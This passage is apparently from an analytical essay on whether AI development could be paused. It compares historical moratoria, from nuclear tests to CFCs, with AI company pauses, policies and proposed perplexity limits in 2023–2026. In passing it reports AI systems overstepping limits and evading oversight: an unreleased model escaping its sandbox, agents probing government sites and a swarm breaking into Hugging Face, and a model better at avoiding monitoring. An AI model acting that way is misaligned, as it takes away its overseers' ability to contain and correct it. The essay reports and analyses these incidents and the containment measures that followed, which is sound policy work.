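Most customers want a working program, a translated contract or a car with straight welds, rather than a frontier model in particular, and existing machines can supply much of this. A halt on large training runs would make some services cheaper for a while, because companies could use their training chips to serve customers instead. Factory owners could keep buying the same robots. The federation counts advances in AI among the reasons it expects sales to grow, so a long halt might lower its forecast for 2029, but robot makers would still have orders.

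The lack of profits outside the technology sector is harder to interpret. Companies may have gained nothing because today's models are not good enough, in which case they want better ones and a halt would frustrate them badly. Or they may not yet have reorganised their work around the models, in which case a halt would do them little harm for some years. Factories took decades to make good use of the electric motor, which supports the second explanation, but software spreads faster and the models have improved faster than motors did. Each explanation is probably true of some firms. Existing machines plainly cannot meet some demands, such as a cure for a rare disease or a robot that can look after an elderly parent. People who hope for these have a better claim to sympathy than shareholders do, and a halt would make them wait.

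Another part of the demand is competitive. A law firm may be satisfied with its AI model until a rival buys a better one, and then want the better model too, even though its clients' cases are no harder than before. A halt that covers all developers removes this demand, because there is no better model for a rival to buy, but a halt that covers only some developers strengthens it, because customers will leave for those still improving their models. Much of the race between AI companies is competitive in this way, so their combined spending is an inflated measure of what society would lose if they all stopped.

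A halt on training would most frustrate the developers of frontier models and their investors, who have paid for computing power expecting to have much better products to sell. Nvidia might do quite well during such a halt if customers kept using its chips, but a halt on chip production would eliminate nearly all its business. These groups are small and wealthy, and a government could in principle compensate them, whereas it could not compensate a whole population for losing its phones and computers.

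Armed forces are harder to satisfy because they need better weapons than the enemy's, and no fixed level of quality meets that need. About five-sixths of the $53.6 billion that the Pentagon wants for drones would go on buying them, shooting down enemy drones and keeping troops supplied, and most of that could proceed with existing software. But an army could accept a halt on stronger military AI only if it believed that the other side had stopped too.

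## Has a technology in demand ever been halted?

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and their military rival, the Soviet Union, all suspended nuclear tests, although weapons designers in all three countries wanted to continue. Scientists and governments have also halted certain genetic experiments, a family of industrial chemicals and a kind of laser. Most of these halts were narrower than a halt on AI training would be, and several were short, but they show that a technology can be halted even when people want it.

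### Nuclear tests

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing an agreement. Each stopped on the understanding that the others would, while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Weapons designers wanted to test new warheads, but radioactive fallout had frightened the public. No inspectors visited the test sites. Each side relied on its own seismographs and on aircraft that collected radioactive dust, which would reveal a large explosion in the air but might miss a small one underground. The definition of a "test" was also vague. The American laboratory at Los Alamos secretly carried out dozens of experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, which officials decided not to count as tests.

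The moratorium lasted almost three years. By the summer of 1961 the talks had stalled, France (which had never joined) had tested its first bombs, and the superpowers were in a crisis over Berlin. At the end of August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb within two days. It carried out more than fifty tests before the end of the year, including the largest explosion anyone has ever set off, so it must have been preparing in secret for months while it kept the moratorium. This was a mild form of breakout, since the Soviet Union resumed testing openly. The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. In 1963 the same three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they were easiest to detect, and went on testing underground. Later treaties added inspections, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification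 and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) studies as a model for AI.

The Baruch Plan, a more ambitious American proposal, had failed in 1946. It would have put atomic energy under international control, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that one group of researchers concluded from this that a rival will not think an AI proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. The 1958 moratorium was easier to accept because both superpowers already had hydrogen bombs.

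### Weapons that armies gave up

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Some armies wanted them. A Chinese manufacturer was already advertising one, and the US Army had been developing its own. The ban does not provide for inspections, and it permits lasers that measure distance or dazzle people temporarily. It has been in force since 1998, and no party to it has openly fielded a banned laser. Armies lost little by agreeing, since a soldier able to aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead.

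Restraint tends to break down for more important weapons. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cites the rules on submarines, poison gas and weapons dropped from the air that states made around the start of the twentieth century. The states wanted restraint but could not maintain it in wartime. States have also forgone some weapons, including neutron bombs and certain bayonets, without any formal agreement.

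Joy's favourite precedent, the American decision in 1969 to abandon biological weapons, is weaker than it looks. A 1972 convention banned the weapons worldwide but created no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme for about two decades. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the convention's problems with those of checking AI systems. Joy was right that one state can give up a dangerous technology, but its rival may see this as an opportunity.

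### Biologists who stopped their own work

The pause in genetic engineering that Michie admired was part of a wider one. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to defer certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting genes from viruses that cause tumours. Many biologists badly wanted to do this work, which promised cheap hormones and fame. No violation came to light, though nobody inspected the laboratories. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, most depended on the same public funders, and the researchers knew one another's plans.

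In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments with graded precautions, which required more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into formal guidelines in June 1976, then relaxed them within a few years as the feared microbes did not appear. The timing helped, because the moratorium ended before there was much of an industry to object to it. Genentech, the first big company in the field, was founded only in 1976.

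The government imposed the next pause in October 2014. After a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. Some virologists wanted these experiments because they might show which viruses could start a pandemic. Compliance was easy to check because the government was paying for the research and could identify the projects, which numbered about twenty. It could only ask privately funded laboratories to join in, and it had no authority over other countries. The pause ended in December 2017, when officials adopted a procedure for reviewing such proposals. The dispute continued, and a new administration paused funding again in May 2025.

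Both halts ended, at least for a time, when someone had written rules to replace them. Arms and environmental treaties seldom provide for such an ending. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed a group of these treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty.

Restraint on editing human embryos has depended mainly on professional norms, backed by law in many countries. Couples who carry inherited diseases are the obvious customers, and the tools are cheap enough for many fertility clinics to use. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create a baby from an edited embryo until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Ethics committees and colleagues were supposed to notice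 anyone who tried, but they failed to stop He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, who announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court found that he had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison.

His breach did not start a race. Other scientists condemned him, China tightened its laws, and for years nobody else announced an edited baby. The norm survived one violation, but that might not be enough for AI. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, observes that the risks of past technologies have mostly grown with the amount built. Someone who worries about nuclear waste will think two power stations are about twice as bad as one, but a single very powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

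### A chemical with substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled the contents of aerosol cans, and hundreds of millions of people used them. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, and in May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, which at first required them only to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments banned nearly all production, from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 in the rest.

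Governments report their production and trade of CFCs, and monitoring stations around the world measure the amounts in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell again. This is the best example in this section of outsiders catching a violation and getting it stopped.

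The Montreal Protocol still holds, largely because people wanted cold food and didn't care which chemicals provided it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) notes that the world moved to a safer class of chemicals, HFCs, and that the Protocol is considered the first United Nations treaty that every country ratified. HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had resisted regulation, but CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue and it could sell the replacements. Nvidia would have much more to lose from a moratorium because it depends almost entirely on data centres.

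### Encryption in the 1990s

US export controls on encryption are a discouraging precedent from computing. The government wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so it classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Software companies wanted to sell it, and banks and online shops needed it. Officials readily licensed only products with short keys, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days by trying them on more than a hundred workstations. The 128-bit keys that Americans could use within the country have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

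American export controls could not keep encryption software in the country. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then gave up. His supporters printed the program's source code as a book, because books were legal to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American companies complained that the controls were losing them customers and achieving nothing, and a federal appeals court treated source code as protected speech. The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

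This restricted exports, not development, and the software it covered could be written on a home computer. It is therefore a poor guide to the training of frontier models, which needs tens of thousands of chips, but a much better one to what happens after a developer publishes a model's weights.

### How researchers chose the cases

These seven cases are a poor sample because they were chosen for their fame. Matthijs Maas, who studied AI governance at Cambridge, searched more widely. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argued that history contains a surprising number of promising technologies that people delayed or left unbuilt. He counted about 160 candidates, many of which needed further investigation. The candidates in a longer version of the essay, *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that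 states undertook or considered, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

Maas thinks we tend to underestimate restraint because people remember the weapons that states built better than the plans they shelved. This is probably true, but a technology may also have failed because it was no good. Maas lists electric cars, for example, and says they lost out in America partly because buyers found petrol engines more masculine, but the batteries of the time seem a likelier explanation. Maas accepts that states dropped some of the projects because the work seemed unworkable or too expensive, or because officials were quarrelling, and finds genuine concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in only a few.

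AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter definition, looking for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. According to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, staff find candidates by brainstorming, reading and asking around, then choose a promising one to study. This is a reasonable way to find out how restraint works, but it cannot show how often people show it. That would require a list of all the technologies that tempted anybody, including the many that nobody resisted, and no such list exists.

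AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* names three cases that the group has investigated. CFCs and the genetic engineering of humans are on a longer list of plausible cases that it has not examined. The three are:

- cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, which might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century;
- nuclear power, where the countries that restricted it gave up $1 billion to $10 billion a year;
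- vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which might have saved at least 100,000 lives during the covid pandemic.

Korzekwa, who summarised this work for the group, credits social norms with much of the restraint, especially where regulators could enforce them. Scientists treated research on cooling the planet as taboo until Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric chemist, published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years the number of papers rose more than twentyfold. This suggests that a few respected people can hold back a field while it is small, which AI research no longer is, and that one of them can end that restraint.

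Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that caution or ethics appears to have slowed. American regulators, for instance, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. The list supports Grace's point that restraint is ordinary well enough. It is less useful for judging a complete halt, because most of the technologies, such as fracking and nuclear energy, went ahead in some countries while others held back.

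### What the successes have in common

Five conditions recur in the halts that lasted. Few organisations were able to carry out the banned activity, outsiders could tell if they did, and customers had alternatives. The technology had modest military value, and everyone whose agreement was needed was alarmed. The scores below are rough judgements.

| Technology | Few producers | Visible activity | Substitutes | Modest military value | Shared alarm | Outcome |
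|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Held about 7 months; rules replaced it |
| Nuclear tests | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Held almost 3 years; collapsed |
| Gain-of-function research | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Held 3 years; review replaced it |
| Embryo editing | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly held; one known breach |
| Blinding lasers | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Still in force |
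| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Still in force |
| Encryption exports | No | No | No | No | No | Failed |
| AI chips | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | – |
| AI software | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | – |
| Robots | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | – |

AI chips score best of the three. Only a few plants make them, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bases its case for verification on chips being expensive and specialised and on frontier developers needing thousands of them. They score only "partly" for visibility because a large data centre is easy to see but the work done inside it is not. Their scores are close to those of nuclear tests, which is mildly encouraging, although the moratorium on those tests collapsed.

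AI software resembles encryption more closely. Fairly few people can still advance the frontier, but anyone can copy their results. Some opponents of a long ban on AI fear that only a global police state could enforce it, since research might move to permissive countries and better methods might eventually let a personal computer do the work. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that such fears have not come true with other technologies. That is fair as history, but the ban on CFCs, for example, never had to stop people from making them on personal computers.

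Robots have too many manufacturers to score well, and their military value ranges from none for a vacuum cleaner to high for a drone. The alarm about robots is mostly about weapons, which governments have held talks on for years. Existing machines are a partial substitute in all three rows, because most customers could keep using what they have.

### Was anything ever worth this much?

An obvious objection is that no technology that was successfully restricted had both the commercial and the military value of AI. CFCs were profitable but had little military use, while nuclear tests were of great military value but profited only a few contractors. Encryption was valuable to both businesses and spies, and attempts to restrict it failed. But they failed partly because software is easy to copy, so we can't tell from this case how much the combination of commercial and military value matters.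 An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) tries to put a number on the difficulty. It grades a problem on the number of parties, the harm each can do to the others, the temptation to defect, the losses if cooperation fails, and the difficulty of enforcement. Each grade is worth ten times the one below, from 10 for low to 10,000 for extreme, and the index is the geometric mean of the five. The most advanced AI scores high twice and extreme three times, which gives

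(1,000² × 10,000³)^(1/5) ≈ 3,981.

The nuclear arms race and climate change each score 1,000. The grades are the author's opinions, and a fourfold difference in score reflects an average difference of only 0.6 of a grade. Heavy losses from failing to cooperate also raise the score, even though they give each side a stronger reason to cooperate.

Nuclear technology as a whole is a partial exception to the reply, because reactors can produce both electricity and material for bombs. Most states have agreed to use reactors for electricity but not for bombs, and to admit inspectors. But the states that already had bombs kept them, so the agreement limited who could have the technology, and nuclear electricity was never as lucrative as AI.

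A technology's total value may matter less than who can collect it. Cooling the planet could be worth more each year than the technology giants are spending on infrastructure, but no company could charge the world for it. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the AI Impacts cases show strong resistance to temptation, and expects the value of AI to be easier to capture. Grace thinks economic forces are weaker than people suppose, and cites penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin shows that people can neglect something valuable for a long time, but they are hardly neglecting AI.

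Grace makes the better argument that a machine that would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else is worth nothing to them, so no economic force pushes them to build it. The makers would have to believe this, and at present many of them do not. People who believe they are in mortal danger will make enormous sacrifices. Carlsmith borrows the example of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money.

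Alarm can also spread quickly, whereas the number of chip factories or the military value of a drone changes slowly. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The demands of frightened people are harder to predict. Korzekwa thinks the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power.

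## Can the companies stop on their own?

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. During the pause, the developers would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The signatories wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

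No laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained in April that the letter lacked technical nuance, but added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have kept to the letter's terms for a while without agreeing to them. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta published the weights of Llama 2, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. Claude 2 and Llama 2 were no stronger than GPT-4, so the letter's terms would have allowed both.

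Anthropic's Dario Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but the signatories also wanted rules and auditors, and work on those can start before any model is dangerous. In September 2026, OpenAI was still drafting such rules during an emergency pause.

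### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

On 19 September 2023, three days before the six months ran out, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. If the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer.

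This promise was unusual because it did not depend on what anyone else did. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it, but only if the rival came close to building human-level AI first.

Anthropic never announced a pause under its policy, but the policy did affect its safeguards. In May 2025 the company applied its third level of protection to a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. However, a company that writes its own rules can also relax them shortly before they apply. Eight days before releasing the model, Anthropic revised the policy so that the security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

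Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contained the promise. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and improve the rest. According to Semafor, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders judge both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

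Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of them no longer trust any safety commitments from AI companies.

### Why a company rarely stops alone

A company that pauses alone loses customers and researchers to its competitors, while everyone shares the reduction in risk. Suppose four companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 7.8 per cent. If one company stops, the chance falls to about 5.9 per cent. If all four stop, the danger from new models disappears, and none of them loses customers or researchers to the others.

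Anthropic went further and argued that a lone pause could do harm. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* quotes the new policy as saying that a pause by one developer while less careful ones went on "could result in a world that is less safe". This is possible. Suppose the company that stops had carried a risk of only 1 per cent, and the other three win its customers and speed up, raising each of their risks from 2 to 2.5 per cent. The total risk then rises from 6.8 to 7.3 per cent.

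The argument holds only if the company is more careful than its rivals, and every company probably believes that about itself. It also leaves out how a leading company affects its rivals' speed. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If a leader's progress pushes its rivals to go faster, a pause by the leader should take some pressure off them, and the field as a whole might slow down. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

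### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026 the pressure to slow down came partly from inside the companies. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies joined an appeal that Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes as a forerunner of OpenAI's later proposals. Employees have some leverage because few people can do this work and rivals will hire those who leave.

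*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment where the company runs experiments. The pause was to last two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for finished tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Axios, 2026) described Astra as a better model that was also better at avoiding monitoring.

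The following week Altman told his staff that OpenAI might try to arrange a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, adds that Astra was so popular that OpenAI had run short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing training, because it can use the training chips to serve customers, although there is no evidence that this was OpenAI's motive.

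A second, wider pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models because of the incident reported in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Work on less capable models could continue, and customers kept using the products they already had.

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, ideally in a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on the framework. It resumed training three days later, without waiting for full safety cases.

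OpenAI did change how it contains its models. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, the strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Stopping the machines therefore seems to be the easier part of a pause. Much like the biologists' pauses, OpenAI's ended when new precautions replaced it, but OpenAI alone wrote the precautions and decided they were good enough.

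The two pauses show that a leading company can stop despite competition. OpenAI paused twice within a few weeks, once "at a real competitive cost" by its own account, and was still a leading company afterwards. But both pauses followed accidents. Anthropic gave up its old promise, which was meant to stop training before an accident.

The pauses were also very short. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, a rival needs 3 to 12 per cent less computing after 11 days, a gap that the company that paused can hope to close. Over six months, the rival's requirement falls by a factor of between 1.7 and nearly 8. OpenAI's experience is therefore little evidence of whether a company could stay competitive through the pause that people asked for in 2023.

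### Keeping a finished model back

A company can also pause the release of a model without pausing development. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety there, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI gave up the sales of a model it had already paid to train. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

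Anthropic has also withheld some of its models from the public. The Chinese article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) describes three of them, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic sells. Anyone who judged the pace of AI by the models on sale would have underestimated it.

A halt on release does not address dangers inside the laboratory, such as the escape from OpenAI's sandbox in August. Amodei believes progress has sped up since the summer of 2026 mainly because AI has become better at building the next generation of models. If he is right, a halt on release alone would not stop the most important use of the models, and might free more chips for it.

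A company that stops on its own may not restrain its rivals either. Anthropic had finished a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but didn't release it then, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

In January 2026, Amodei still thought that slowing AI down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) contrasts this with his essay of 12 September, which calls for developers to slow the improvement of their models. The speed of recent progress and the break-in at Hugging Face had changed his mind. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

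His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The plan includes China, though press accounts differ on this. The companies' agreement would cover only democratic countries, but the third step extends to authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". In his November sequel, Amodei names China and says the United States should also maintain its export controls.

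He does not want a moratorium. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first has much to do with feasibility. The other two explain why he opposes a pause, and they make one less feasible only because he runs one of the companies that would have to agree.

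Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and offered outside evaluators the same access. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the call, though earlier in the year he and Amodei had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.

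The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya saw the essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning about commercial incentives but notes that Anthropic is winning the race, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and has boasted of a potential $30 trillion market. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

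A slowdown that applied to everyone would benefit whichever company was ahead when it began. The critics may be wrong about Amodei's motives, but companies that are behind have good reason to read the terms carefully, as the Soviet Union did with the Baruch Plan. Anthropic's policy promises a delay under two conditions, and Anthropic came close to meeting both. It was arguably in the lead, and Amodei was warning of a possible disaster within a year, but the company has not announced a delay under the policy.

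Anthropic did commit to the outside evaluators, and it has since begun working with some. The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed later that month, recommends similar steps. Puel calls Anthropic's commitment modest, which is fair, but also calls it the first unilateral commitment by any laboratory, which overlooks the promise that Anthropic had dropped in February. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors matter because a government can punish the bank. An evaluator invited in by the company can report a broken promise and embarrass the company, but cannot stop a training run.

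### A limit measured by perplexity

Companies that want to slow down together need to know how fast each of them is going. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure called perplexity, an idea that Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported the next day. In pretraining, the guessing stage of training, a model gives each possible next fragment a probability. If it gives the fragments that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

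loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives the right fragment a probability of one half in half of its guesses, and one eighth in the rest, has a perplexity of 4. This means that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity for every company's model.

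Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

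A limit on perplexity has one large advantage over a cap on computing, because better training methods don't weaken it. A model that reaches a given perplexity with a tenth of the chips has still reached it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes an employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, so a cap at that level would not have covered them.

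Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but saw three problems with the measure.

Perplexity does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and now accounts for much of models' usefulness. Another Chinese article, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined scale of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

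His second objection is that companies could cheat while giving up almost nothing. A developer could adjust the training so that the loss looked worse but the model stayed as capable, for example by making it less confident in all its guesses without changing which one it ranked first. His third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to work more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

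In practice, a common limit would also require a common test, on texts that no company had used in training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's point that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

Kaplan would keep perplexity but also track a model's overall ability after training, its skill at evading monitors, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but they are harder to define, and having four measures instead of one gives companies more to argue about. His objections count against using perplexity as the only limit, and they would apply equally if a government imposed that limit.

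The exchange did lead to some disclosure. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors where the company stood, and Anthropic published its own figures 12 days later. Altman had matched Amodei's offer on evaluators just as readily. Companies seem willing to copy each other's restraint when it means giving up information or some privacy. None has yet offered to stop training if the others do, which would be a far greater sacrifice.

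### Would a joint halt be legal?

Such an offer might break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and American courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without asking whether it was reasonable. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the country's big carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution-control equipment, and they settled. A pact between AI companies to develop their models more slowly would look rather similar, though it would delay a hazard rather than a safeguard.

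An agreement among companies to stop may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society and refused to consider the argument that competition itself was unsafe. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

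The law still allows the companies to share safety research, work on technical standards and lobby together for legislation. Each can also adopt a limit on its own, as Pachocki proposes. This may be legally safer than a contract, though a court could still infer an agreement if the companies had plainly arranged the limits among themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse, and set out how to structure safety talks in the meantime.

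Competition law is therefore a real obstacle to a binding joint halt, but it does not excuse the companies for doing nothing. It did not prevent OpenAI from pausing alone in September, and it did not require Anthropic to drop its promise in February. Congress could exempt safety agreements from competition law, but if it were willing to let the companies stop together, it could also order them to stop.

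## Can a government order a halt at home?

Unlike a company, a government can stop all the competitors at once by law, and a US order would reach nearly every frontier developer outside China. Some of the people it would bind have said they would support something like it. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, collects their remarks. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. A national law would reassure them that competing companies were pausing, but not that other countries were.

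### Who could give the order?

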